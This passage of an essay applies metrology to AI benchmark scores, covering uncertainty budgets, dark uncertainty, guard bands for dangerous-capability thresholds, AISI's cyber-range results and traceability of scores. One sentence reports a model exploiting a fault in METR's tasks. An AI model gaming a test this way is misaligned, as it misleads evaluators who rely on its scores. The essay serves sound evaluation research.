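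Applying one correction to both models would remove this row from the calculated budget, but only on the assumption that the grader treats them equally. Fiedler's biology experiment showed that this assumption can be badly wrong, and adding questions does not reduce a single judge's preference for one system. Each correlation in the table needs evidence, just as each standard uncertainty does. For items and wordings, the evaluator can estimate the correlation from a pilot in which both models answer the same questions with the same set of wordings.

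### Dark uncertainty

Comparing results from different laboratories can test whether their uncertainty budgets are complete. If they are, the results should differ by about as much as the stated uncertainties predict. In analytical chemistry they often differ by more. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared uncertainties calculated with the GUM approach with the spread of results between laboratories using the same methods, and found that the calculated uncertainties tended to be substantially smaller. They called the missing part dark uncertainty.

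The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) suggests two explanations: chemists can easily overlook an important contribution to the uncertainty, and they may unconsciously favour certain information when they assess it. A laboratory cannot find either problem by repeating its own measurements.

Laboratories can estimate the size of the dark part with a random-effects model. If laboratory $k$ reports $x_k$, then

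$$x_k = \mu + \lambda_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the error that the laboratory's budget covers and $\lambda_k$ is an additional error particular to that laboratory. The standard deviation of $\lambda_k$ is the dark uncertainty. NIST's Consensus Builder, a program for combining results from several laboratories, takes such a component into account.

Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, applied this kind of model to three methods of measuring lines about 13 nanometres wide on semiconductor samples. The model gave a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm and a total uncertainty of ±0.8 nm for the combined result. A model that assumed the three methods agreed understated the total uncertainty by up to a factor of five. Dixson and colleagues also observed that dark uncertainty had become relatively more important as improvements to the methods shrank the known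 uncertainties.

The same calculation works for benchmarks. Suppose four laboratories test the model from the worked budget on the same 400 questions and report 70%, 64%, 74% and 68%. They share any error from the choice of questions, so their disagreement must come from the other sources. Prompt wording, server and scaffold, grader correction and run-to-run variation should together produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but the reported scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The dark uncertainty is then $\sqrt{4.2^2 - 2.4^2}$ = 3.4 points, and including it in one laboratory's budget raises the expanded uncertainty from 6.4 to 9.4 points. Four laboratories are too few for a precise estimate, but an excess this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

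Anthropic discovered that memory limits affect Terminal-Bench scores when its own scores disagreed in this way with the official leaderboard. Once an evaluator has identified such a cause, they can give it its own row in the budget or include it in the definition of the measurand.

Selective reporting can also cause disagreement that no budget covers. The worked budget treats the prompt wording as a random choice, so it doesn't account for a developer who tries several wordings and reports the best score. Messing simulated this practice on a scale from 1 to 5 and found that picking the best of ten configurations added 0.26 points. Averaging over five wordings and three judges reduced this gain by 46%.

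### Does the total convey false precision?

"±6.4" looks exact, but one row of the budget depends on six wordings and another on a judgement about servers. Thompson (2014) raises a similar concern about metrology in *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement*, arguing that undue emphasis on traceability and on one approach to uncertainty has become counterproductive and has distracted chemists.

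The evaluator can check how much the least certain figures affect the total. A standard deviation from six values has a relative uncertainty of about 32%, so the 1.2 points for wording could easily be 0.8 or 1.6, which would make the combined uncertainty 3.1 or 3.4 instead of 3.2. The judgement about servers matters more, because widening its limits from ±2 to ±4 would raise the expanded uncertainty to 7.6. The evaluator could reasonably report 70% with an expanded uncertainty of "about 6 to 8 points" and publish the table so that readers can substitute their own limits.

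Leaving out the doubtful rows would make the problem worse, because it treats their uncertainty as zero. Messing found that standard uncertainties calculated from a single configuration were 57% too small on MMLU and 43% too small on AILuminate, compared with estimates that included the other sources of uncertainty.

Dark uncertainty strengthens the objection. In the example with four laboratories, even the most careful evaluation of the four rows would not have revealed the extra 3.4 points. Until other laboratories have repeated the measurement, the total includes only the effects that one evaluator thought of, and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

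The budget ranks the sources of uncertainty more reliably than it estimates their total. In the worked budget, items and runs would remain the largest source even if each of the other figures were 30% too small. Messing's simulations also support relying on the ranking, since they identified the most useful improvement 98% of the time under the standard assumptions. Messing considers a pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three runs, about 180 calls, enough to find the largest source. Intervals need more data, because with only three wordings, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time.

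## How should the uncertainty enter a decision about a capability threshold?

The uncertainty of a score matters most when a decision depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of 12 companies, most of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare evaluation results with them. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Metrologists call this kind of check conformity assessment, and JCGM published a guide to it in 2012.

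### Tolerance limits, acceptance limits and guard bands

A tolerance limit is the highest or lowest permitted true value of a property. If a regulation allows at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, a sample containing 10.3 violates it, whatever the instrument shows. But inspectors see only the instrument's reading, so they also need an acceptance limit, the highest or lowest measured value that counts as a pass.

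The simplest rule makes the two limits equal. A sample that measures just under 10 then passes, even though the chance that it violates the regulation is close to 50%. JCGM calls passing a sample that violates the regulation false acceptance, and failing one that complies false rejection. The inspector can make false acceptance rarer by lowering the acceptance limit, for example to 9.5. The gap between the two limits, called a guard band, makes false rejection more common, because a sample with a true value of 9.7 will now usually fail.

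A guard band can also lie on the other side of the tolerance limit. In one of JCGM's examples, police measure speeds with a relative standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. They should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more.

JCGM leaves the choice of limits to whoever is responsible for the consequences. For a dangerous capability, false acceptance means treating a model as under the threshold when it is over, which may harm the public. False rejection leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay the release. If false acceptance is the worse mistake, the guard band belongs below the threshold, as in the mercury example.

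### A score of 45.5% and a limit of 50%

Suppose a policy counts a model as under a threshold if its true accuracy on a certain kind of question is below 50%. The model scores 45.5% on 400 questions. (These figures are invented.) For an upper tolerance limit $T$ and a standard uncertainty $u$, the acceptance limit is

$$A = T - zu$$

where $z$ is 1.64 if the evaluator wants 95% confidence that a model which passes is really under the limit. This is smaller than the usual 1.96 because only errors in one direction can cause a false acceptance.

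The sampling of questions and answers alone gives a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points. Including the uncertainty from the prompt wording, the server and the grader raises it to 3.3 points.

| | Sampling only | Fuller budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uncertainty | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Guard band | 4.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Acceptance limit | 45.9% | 44.6% |
| Chance that the true accuracy is 50% or more | 3.6% | 8.6% |
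| Result for a score of 45.5% | Pass | Fail |

The same score passes with the short budget and fails with the fuller one. If the fuller budget is right but the evaluator uses the 45.9% limit, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 50% has an 11% chance of passing, about twice the 5% the evaluator intended.

There is still a 91% chance that the model is under the threshold, so failing this test does not show that it is over. To show that with the same confidence, the evaluator would need a score above 55.4%. Scores between 44.6% and 55.4% show neither, and JCGM mentions performing another measurement as one possible response. For a score of 45.5% to pass, the standard uncertainty would have to fall to 2.7 points, which would take about 880 questions instead of 400, provided that the score stayed the same. The evaluator should fix the size of the larger test in advance, because testing until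 the score passes gives a model that is over the threshold several chances to pass.

The confidence level also needs to be set in advance. JCGM cites an ISO standard whose default guard band is two standard uncertainties. Under that rule, the acceptance limit would be 45.0% even for the short budget, and the model would fail both times. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the 45.5% result can therefore choose the verdict. JCGM defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body, has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore measurement uncertainty.

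OpenAI at first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability, at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model met the threshold.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

The normal approximation behind these limits fails when a test consists of a few long attempts. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports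 that in May a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

For counts this small, an evaluator can compute an exact interval from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more completions in 10 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The intervals, assuming independent attempts, are:

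| Completions in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The two intervals mostly overlap. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% success rate, a gap of three or more completions would still occur about a quarter of the time. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger, because it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

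Suppose a policy set its threshold at completing The Last Ones in half of all attempts. With 95% one-sided confidence, a model given ten attempts would count as under the threshold only if it succeeded at most once, and as over only if it succeeded at least nine times. Two to eight successes would be inconclusive, as all three results on this range are.

The intervals also apply only to this one simulated network. Ten attempts at the same attack do not measure how much success rates differ between networks, and AISI has only two ranges. It could get more information from each attempt by counting completed steps (Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 in April), but the average number of steps is a different measurand from the chance of a complete takeover.

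### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If the question is whether a model can ever complete the attack, one success is enough to show that it can. A success doesn't count if the model found a leaked solution or exploited a fault in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks. Nobody needs to estimate how much the model would have improved with better elicitation, because that could only have strengthened the finding.

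Ten failures in ten attempts answer much less. A model with success rate $p$ fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. An attacker who made ten attempts with a model at that rate would succeed at least once 95% of the time. An evaluator would need to see 59 consecutive failures to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

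Even then, the bound holds only for the procedure that the evaluator used. Mythos Preview failed in April on Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching those systems. Its performance on the ranges was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The newer version succeeded in May, so the April failures were not a lasting limit of the model, although the April version might not have succeeded even with more help.

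Success on a range is also limited evidence, because AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### A guard band for an error without a bound

A guard band protects against errors whose size the evaluator can state, and for under-elicitation this is often impossible. In the 50% example, the evaluator could widen the guard band by the largest gain that better elicitation might bring:

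| Largest gain assumed | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 44.6% |
| 10 points | 34.6% |
| 20 points | 24.6% |
| 40 points | 4.6% |

At 45 points, even a score of zero does not pass. If nobody can defend a bound, no score can show that the model is under the threshold, however many questions it answered. Gains larger than the 5.4-point guard band are realistic. McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain of 11.7 points on FrontierMath from raising the token limit alone.

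The solution is to specify a level of elicitation effort in the threshold, such as two weeks' work by a skilled team. If the evaluators do that work, the guard band has to cover only the remaining measurement errors. The result then applies only to attackers with similar resources, and the developer has to test again when better methods appear.

### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

Google DeepMind uses a margin, which it calls a safety buffer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets "alert thresholds" slightly below them. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

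The buffer resembles a guard band, but Google DeepMind describes it as a margin for progress, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next scheduled assessment. Neither the definition of an alert threshold nor the description of the risk management process gives a figure for measurement error. If the buffer also has to cover measurement error, less of it remains for progress. With an alert threshold 10 points below a limit and the fuller uncertainty budget given above, measurement error would take up 5.4 points and leave 4.6 for progress.

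Google DeepMind writes that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out capabilities than its own evaluators do, and that this calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the company's response may include moving the alert threshold. This departs from JCGM's practice of setting the decision rule beforehand, because the company would be changing the limit after seeing the result. Moving the threshold is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders could not tell whether the new threshold was better calibrated or just more lenient unless the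 company published its reasons.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, goes further by requiring companies that sign the code to define measurable risk tiers and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, and the chapter gives under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments as examples of what to consider. Companies must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code sets no minimum size or calculation method for the margin, so a company could use a guard band like the one above or an expert's judgement.

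### Rough thresholds

A sceptic could reply that this precision isn't worth much, because the thresholds are themselves rough judgements. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 50% on a set of questions. If the experts had picked 51% instead, the acceptance limit for the fuller budget would have been 45.6%, and the model with 45.5% would have passed. Many thresholds are not numerical. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, requires that a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and somebody has to judge which test results demonstrate that.

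JCGM accepts that limits can be uncertain in this way, for example in food safety and environmental protection, where the consequences of a wrong decision are hard to assess. But it states that this uncertainty is unrelated to measurement uncertainty. Its guide treats the limit as fixed and covers only whether the item meets it. An evaluator should also keep the two uncertainties separate because, if the experts have already lowered the threshold to allow for poor tests, adding a guard band would allow for them twice.

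Even when the limit is rough, a guard band is useful because of its effect on incentives. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 53% and the rule, without a guard band, is to score below 50%. The model passes about 0.1% of the time if the standard uncertainty is 1 point, but 18% of the time if it is 3.3 points, so a developer whose model is over the limit benefits from a less precise test. A guard band based on the fuller uncertainty budget reduces that 18% to about 0.5%. It also gives a developer whose model is under the limit a reason to improve the test, because a smaller uncertainty raises the acceptance limit.

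The objection does hold against exact decimals. When experts would accept any threshold between 40% and 60%, the difference between 45.9% and 44.6% is weak evidence about danger, and a round margin of 5 or 10 points, set in advance, would work just as well. A score inside that margin should lead to further tests or precautionary safeguards.

Thresholds may become more exact if companies have to share them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for common capability limits that would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published because they come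 from its internal code. A guard band could not make the values comparable, since two laboratories might be applying the same limit to different quantities.

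## Can a result be traceable without a physical unit?

Two laboratories can apply the same limit only if their results share a common reference. For weighing, that reference is the kilogram. A percentage of correct answers has no physical unit, but under JCGM's definition of traceability, the reference can also be a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. Laboratories already rely on such references when they count blood cells, test the hardness of steel or measure hormones.

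### Counting correct answers

A benchmark score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* describes two ways to trace a ratio, either to a standard for the ratio itself or to separate standards for the numerator and the denominator. No one maintains a standard for a score such as "71% correct", so the two counts have to be traced separately. The number of items is rarely in doubt, so the remaining problem is to find a standard for the number of correct answers.

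Metrologists conventionally trace a result without a physical unit to "the unit one", which the International System of Units (SI) assigns to counts and to ratios of like quantities. The 2019 text of the SI Brochure, the system's official description, allows formal traceability of counts through "appropriate, validated measurement procedures". According to BIPM (2024), a revision in August 2024 clarified the text on such quantities without changing their status.

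Possolo and colleagues find the 2019 sentence somewhat cryptic and disagree with the convention. In their example, a technician examines 100 white blood cells and finds that 63 are neutrophils, one of several types. They write that tracing the 63 to the unit one is as unproductive as saying that 63 × 1 = 63. The technician needs the whole numbers and a standard for what a neutrophil is. The standard could be a collection of images showing how much neutrophils vary, with a description of features such as a nucleus with several lobes. The SI has no such standard, so Possolo and colleagues conclude that counts must be traceable to other references.

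The *Report of the CCU/CCQM Workshop* (2023), on a meeting of two international metrology committees, shows that some metrologists still place counts within the SI. The dispute makes little practical difference to an evaluator, because both sides want a full description of what the laboratory counted. Richard Brown of the UK's National Physical Laboratory told the workshop that we must decide what counts as "something" before we count "some things".

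On a benchmark, that decision is the rule for what counts as correct. Suppose a model answers 200 chemistry questions, and 128 answers are clearly right, 52 are clearly wrong, and 20 give the right number but omit the unit. A laboratory that marks those 20 wrong reports a score of 64%, and one that marks them right reports 74%, even though both counted correctly.

An AI equivalent of the neutrophil images would be a written rule and a reference set of answers whose marks experts have agreed on. A laboratory could run its grader on this set, work out the grader's error rates and use them to correct its scores. This would be a calibration in the metrological sense, with the reference set as the standard. The traceability chain would run from the score through the grader and the reference set to the rule.

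The reference set would need to be chosen carefully. In *Quantities with the unit one*, Blattner asks whether a single red car is enough to calibrate a "red-car-counter", and under what conditions. Likewise, a few obviously correct answers would not show whether a grader accepts persuasive wrong ones. The set would also need answers from models similar to the one under test, because Fiedler found that a grader's error rates can differ between models.

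### Classifications with a probability

Each mark in the count is a classification. Metrologists use the term nominal property for a characteristic, such as blood group or species, whose values are names with no magnitude. JCGM's current vocabulary reserves the word "measurement" for quantities and uses "examination" for nominal properties. NIST uses "measurement" for both. The GUM, which deals with quantities, does not explain how to state the uncertainty of a classification.

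In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose giving a probability for every possible class. They developed the framework at the National Physical Laboratory for models that classify data such as heart rhythms or land cover in satellite images. The model is the measuring instrument in those applications, so on a benchmark the framework suits the grader better than the model under test.

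Possolo and colleagues give the example of one position in a strand of DNA, where the base is adenine with 93% probability, guanine with 4%, cytosine with 2% and thymine with 1%. One way to summarise such a result in a single number is the normalised entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_K p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$. It is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. For the DNA base it is 0.23. Bilson and colleagues also consider statistics that use only the probability of the most likely class, which are simpler but ignore how the remaining probability is spread.

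For a benchmark score, the probabilities are more useful than the entropy. If answer $i$ deserves its mark with probability $\pi_i$, the number of correct answers has expected value $\sum \pi_i$ and, if the doubts about different answers are independent, variance $\sum \pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. Suppose each of the 20 chemistry answers without a unit has a 70% chance of deserving the mark. The expected score is then (128 + 14)/200 = 71%, and the classification adds a standard uncertainty of 1.0 percentage points.

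But the 20 doubts may not be independent. If they all depend on whether an answer needs its unit, the 20 answers are either all right or all wrong, and the standard uncertainty is 4.6 points. Asking the developers what they intended would remove this uncertainty, but marking more answers would not reduce it.

A classification can also be traceable. Possolo and colleagues say it cannot be traceable to the SI, but they accept traceability to a reference that the relevant community recognises. For a reference material made from the plant *Ginkgo biloba*, NIST identified the species by sequencing its DNA and expressed its confidence on a four-level scale from "ambiguous" to "most confident". It certifies an identity only at the highest level.

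A benchmark developer who adopted the same rule would keep only answers the experts were sure how to mark. The resulting reference set would be reliable but too easy, because a grader could do very well on it and still misjudge borderline answers, where Messing's AILuminate judges mostly disagreed. It would be better to include borderline answers and give each one a probability instead of a firm label.

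### Hardness and enzyme activity

For some quantities, metrologists make the procedure itself the reference. In a Rockwell C hardness test, a technician presses a diamond cone of specified shape into a metal with a small force, raises the force to a specified higher value, and then returns to the small force. The hardness is

$$\text{HRC} = 100 - \frac{h}{0.002\ \text{mm}}$$

where $h$ is the permanent increase in the depth of the dent. An increase of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. The force and the depth have physical units, but the number 60 has a meaning only under this procedure. Laboratories check their machines on reference blocks, pieces of metal whose hardness a higher-level laboratory has already measured.

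JCGM's vocabulary classifies Rockwell C hardness as an ordinal quantity, one whose values have an order but no unit. A steel at 60 is harder than one at 50, but the difference of 10 has no physical meaning. A hardness result can still be traceable, because a note to JCGM's definition of traceability requires a procedure used as a reference to include a unit only if the quantity is not ordinal.

Medical laboratories use a procedure as the reference for enzyme activity, even though it has an SI unit. They measure how fast the enzyme drives a chemical reaction, and that rate depends on the conditions. Theodorsson (2022), in *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020*, explains that results from different laboratories are comparable only under the same conditions, so the reference procedure is part of the definition of the measurand. The procedure must be internationally agreed and specify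 the equipment, reagents, reaction conditions and calculation in enough detail for any qualified laboratory to reproduce it.

A reference laboratory runs this procedure to assign values to reference materials, often pooled human samples, so hospitals do not have to run it themselves. Manufacturers calibrate their own methods with these materials and pass the values on to the hospital's device, and each step adds uncertainty. The materials must be commutable, meaning that a change of method affects them in the same way as it affects patients' samples. Otherwise, a correction based on the reference material will give wrong results for patients.

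An AI benchmark could follow this model. ARC Prize's Standard harness already specifies much of a procedure, but a reference procedure would also need wider agreement, and other laboratories would need to be able to run it. Letting them run it conflicts with keeping the items secret to prevent contamination. A compromise would be to give the items only to a few approved laboratories.

AI evaluators also lack an accepted equivalent of the hardness block, something with a known score that a laboratory could use to test its whole set-up. With one, Anthropic could have noticed that its memory limits were affecting its Terminal-Bench scores without comparing them with the leaderboard.

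Commutability would be hard to achieve. Suppose a laboratory used Claude Opus 4.6 as its reference model for sycophancy questions. Claude scored 16.8 points lower with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold than when answering directly, so the laboratory would add 16.8 points to every map-reduce score. Claude's score would then match its direct-answering score, but Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher with the scaffold, so its adjusted score would be 35.6 points too high.

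### Units by agreement

Some biological substances are too complex or too variable for chemists to define completely. For many of these, the World Health Organization (WHO) distributes a reference preparation in ampoules and assigns a number of International Units to each ampoule. A laboratory compares the effect of a sample with that of a known amount of the preparation. The size of the unit is arbitrary. If the WHO had assigned twice as many units to each ampoule, every result would double, but the ratios between results would stay the same.

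The *Glossary* (2023) of the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine uses the term "international conventional calibrator" for a calibrator whose value comes from international agreement and is not traceable to the SI. Theodorsson explains that manufacturers can still claim traceability to International Units if their chain of calibrations reproduces the unit consistently.

This is one of six cases in ISO's *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2020), the standard on traceability for medical tests, better known as ISO 17511:

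| What the chain rests on | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reference procedures and a primary reference material | The substance is well defined and available in pure form |
| A primary reference procedure that defines the measurand | Enzyme activity |
| A reference procedure calibrated with one particular calibrator | The procedure detects only part of a molecule |
| An international conventional calibrator | The value comes from international agreement |
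| An international harmonisation protocol | No reference procedure and no suitable calibrator exist |
| A manufacturer's own arbitrarily defined material | Nothing above the manufacturer exists |

According to JCTLM (2021), results should be traceable to the SI whenever possible, and the standard offers alternatives when they cannot be. One of these, the harmonisation protocol, was new in the 2020 edition. A companion standard, ISO 21151, sets out the requirements for such a protocol. When this alternative is used, the protocol is the highest level of traceability, according to the summary published by ASN, Senegal's standards body.

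Most benchmark scores today resemble the last row, because one organisation chooses the items, writes the rules and runs the software. If that organisation documents its traceability chain and keeps the reference stable, it can compare its own results over time, but the chain does not connect them to anyone else's.

Harmonisation would be the next step up, and it requires no theory of what the benchmark measures. In the dark uncertainty example, the four laboratories' scores for the same model averaged 69%. Under a simple protocol, the laboratory that reported 64% would add 5 points to its later scores, and the one that reported 74% would subtract 5.

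This works only if each laboratory's offset is about the same for other models, which the protocol would have to test with several models of different kinds. Harmonisation also brings the laboratories into agreement without showing that their scores are correct. If all four use the same faulty answer key, their harmonised scores will share its errors.

An AI counterpart of the International Unit would need a stable reference that many laboratories could use, a value assigned to that reference, and a body with the authority to assign it. It would also need a plan for replacing the reference when it runs out or becomes unsuitable, including a period in which laboratories compare the old reference with the new one.

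### Is ability a quantity?

The precedents so far concern things that laboratories can count, classify or put through a procedure. An underlying ability, such as skill in mathematics, raises a further problem because it may have an order but no unit. In cancer staging, for example, stage III is worse than stage II, but the step from I to II need not equal the step from III to IV.

The psychologist Joel Michell raised this objection to his own field in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). He argued that it is an empirical question whether an attribute is a quantity, and that psychologists had mostly assumed the answer instead of testing it. If the differences between levels of an ability have no definite size, a calibration that adds 0.3 to every estimate has no clear meaning, and neither does an uncertainty of ±0.3.

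Item response theory does not settle the matter by producing numbers. In its simplest form, a model with ability $\theta$ gets an item of difficulty $b$ right with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta} + e^{b}} = \frac{A}{A + B}, \qquad A = e^{\theta},\quad B = e^{b}$$

Both forms make identical predictions, so test results cannot show which scale has the right spacing. Three AI models with abilities 1, 2 and 3 on the $\theta$ scale are equally spaced, but on the $A$ scale they are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is almost three times the first. Only the order of the models is the same on both scales.

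Evaluators can test the equation, however, because it requires the gap between two AI models, measured in log-odds, to be the same on every item. If the stronger model succeeds 73% of the time on items where the weaker one succeeds 50% of the time, it should succeed 23% of the time on items where the weaker one succeeds 10% of the time. The pattern would be violated if each model did better than the other on some items. Psychometricians disagree about whether even a perfect fit would prove that ability is a quantity, but a poor fit would count against this scale.

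Denny Borsboom argues in *Measuring the Mind* (2005) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Showing that scores are repeatable or correlate with other scores is not enough to meet this condition. A laboratory could perfectly calibrate its procedure for BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and still measure mostly reasoning rather than bias.

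Luca Mari, Mark Wilson and Andrew Maul defend a broader view of measurement in *Measurement across the Sciences* (2021). They treat physical and psychological measurement within one framework, using reading comprehension ability as one example, and do not restrict measurement to quantities. They judge a measurement by whether the process gives justified information about the property itself and whether different people can interpret the result in the same way. This partly answers Michell's objection, because a property would not need a unit before anyone could measure it. It helps less with Borsboom's, because the evaluator still has to show that the result depends on the intended property.

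A result can be traceable to a scale that only ranks things, such as the Mohs scale in mineralogy. The Mohs scale orders minerals by which ones scratch which, from talc to diamond. Possolo and colleagues explain that one can trace a result to this scale by scratch-testing a sample against a collection of the ten reference minerals. The result places the sample between two minerals but doesn't measure the distance between them.

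For AI models, the equivalent would be a ladder of reference tasks, with each model's position given by the hardest task it can do. The uncertainty in that position could be expressed as a probability for each rung, as in the framework of Bilson and colleagues. But unlike a mineral that scratches quartz, which also scratches everything softer, an AI model may solve a hard problem and fail an easier one. A ladder would therefore need to cover a skill narrow enough that the order of difficulty is nearly the same for different models.

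Michell's objection does not affect benchmark accuracy, the expected score on a fixed set of items. On a 200-item benchmark, a difference of 5 percentage points is 10 correct answers anywhere on the scale. Generalized accuracy is also a proportion, so its differences have a definite size. But tracing it requires a second identification rule, which specifies the items that belong to the population. Nobody can say how well a sample of "graduate-level chemistry questions" represents the rest without a definition of that phrase.

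The dispute among Michell, Borsboom, and Mari, Wilson and Maul applies to the underlying ability, and it matters whenever a reader treats equal gains in accuracy as equal gains in ability. A rise from 40% to 50% and one from 80% to 90% both mean 20 more correct answers out of 200. Judging whether they represent the same improvement in chemistry requires a scale of ability that nobody has yet justified.

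## Could fixed models or human performance serve as the reference?

Four things might serve as a reference for AI benchmarks, as the reference block does for hardness tests: a model that never changes, a pair of models that fix a scale, the time skilled people need for a task, and the share of people who can do it.

A reference must have an assigned value with a stated uncertainty, stay the same for years, and be usable by other laboratories. It must also be commutable, meaning that a change of procedure affects it in the same way as it affects the systems under test.

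### A frozen model as a check on the laboratory

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. When a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy and run it. The copy does not wear out, and a checksum, a short code computed from the file, reveals any alteration. Outsiders cannot make this check on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI systems can shift internally in ways nobody can observe directly.

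Suppose a group of laboratories chose an open-weight model and a benchmark of 198 items as their reference. The chain down to an ordinary laboratory would have four links (with invented numbers):

1. The group writes a reference procedure that fixes the items, prompt, scaffold, token limit, number format and grader.
2. Reference laboratories run the model 15 times under this procedure. It averages 62.0%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.4 points, and this becomes its assigned value.
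3. Another laboratory downloads the model, verifies the checksum and runs the same items three times on its own set-up. It gets 58.0%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.8 points.
4. The laboratory compares the two values. Its score is 4.0 points too low, and the difference has a standard uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.8^2}$ = 0.9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The measurand here is benchmark accuracy, so the choice of items adds no uncertainty. Three runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing a fault that lowers the score by 3 points.

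Such a check would catch a token limit that cuts answers off, a prompt in the wrong format, missing items or a grader that rejects valid answers. The certificate should list the model's success rate on every item as well as the average, because points gained from a lenient grader can offset points lost to cut-off answers. The laboratory should also submit its result before it sees the assigned value, or it may stop looking for faults once the two match. The check would miss an error that every laboratory shares, such as a wrong answer key.

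Rounding can differ between hardware set-ups, so the same weights can produce different outputs, and the procedure has to specify the number format. The model also needs a score well away from 0% and 100%, so that a fault can move the score noticeably up or down. Leaked items matter less than usual, because a frozen model cannot learn them later.

Evaluators already collect some of the data for such checks. Epoch AI lists results for several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from both the developer's own service and outside companies that run the same weights. If two services run identical weights with identical settings, a gap beyond chance means at least one has changed something. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that it takes the highest score across providers and settings because it wants the upper end of what each model can do. That is sensible for elicitation,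 but it discards the evidence of a faulty service and biases the score slightly upward. If two services are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score is 1.1 points too high on average.

### Why agreement may not carry over to a stronger model

Suppose the laboratory fixes its fault, now gets 61.8% for the reference model, and then tests a much stronger model on the same set-up. The reference model answers in about 2,000 tokens, so the laboratory's limit of 16,000 tokens never affected it. The stronger model needs 50,000 tokens on hard questions, so the limit cuts it off and it loses those marks. The check with the reference model was sound, but it covered only answers much shorter than these.

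Memory limits can have the same effect, because only a capable agent tries methods that need a lot of memory. Graders can also have this effect if a stronger model's wrong answers are more persuasive. If the stronger model is available only through its developer's service, the check covers the laboratory's items, scaffold and grader but not the computers that run the model.

A laboratory can run several models under both the reference procedure and its own to check whether the two procedures differ by a similar amount for each model. If its own scores are too low by 4.0 points for the reference model and by 3.6, 4.3 and 4.1 points for three others, it has some grounds for adding 4 points to a new model's score. If the shortfalls are 4.0, 0.5, 9 and −2 points, the laboratory can still use the reference model to detect that something is wrong, but not to correct other models' scores.

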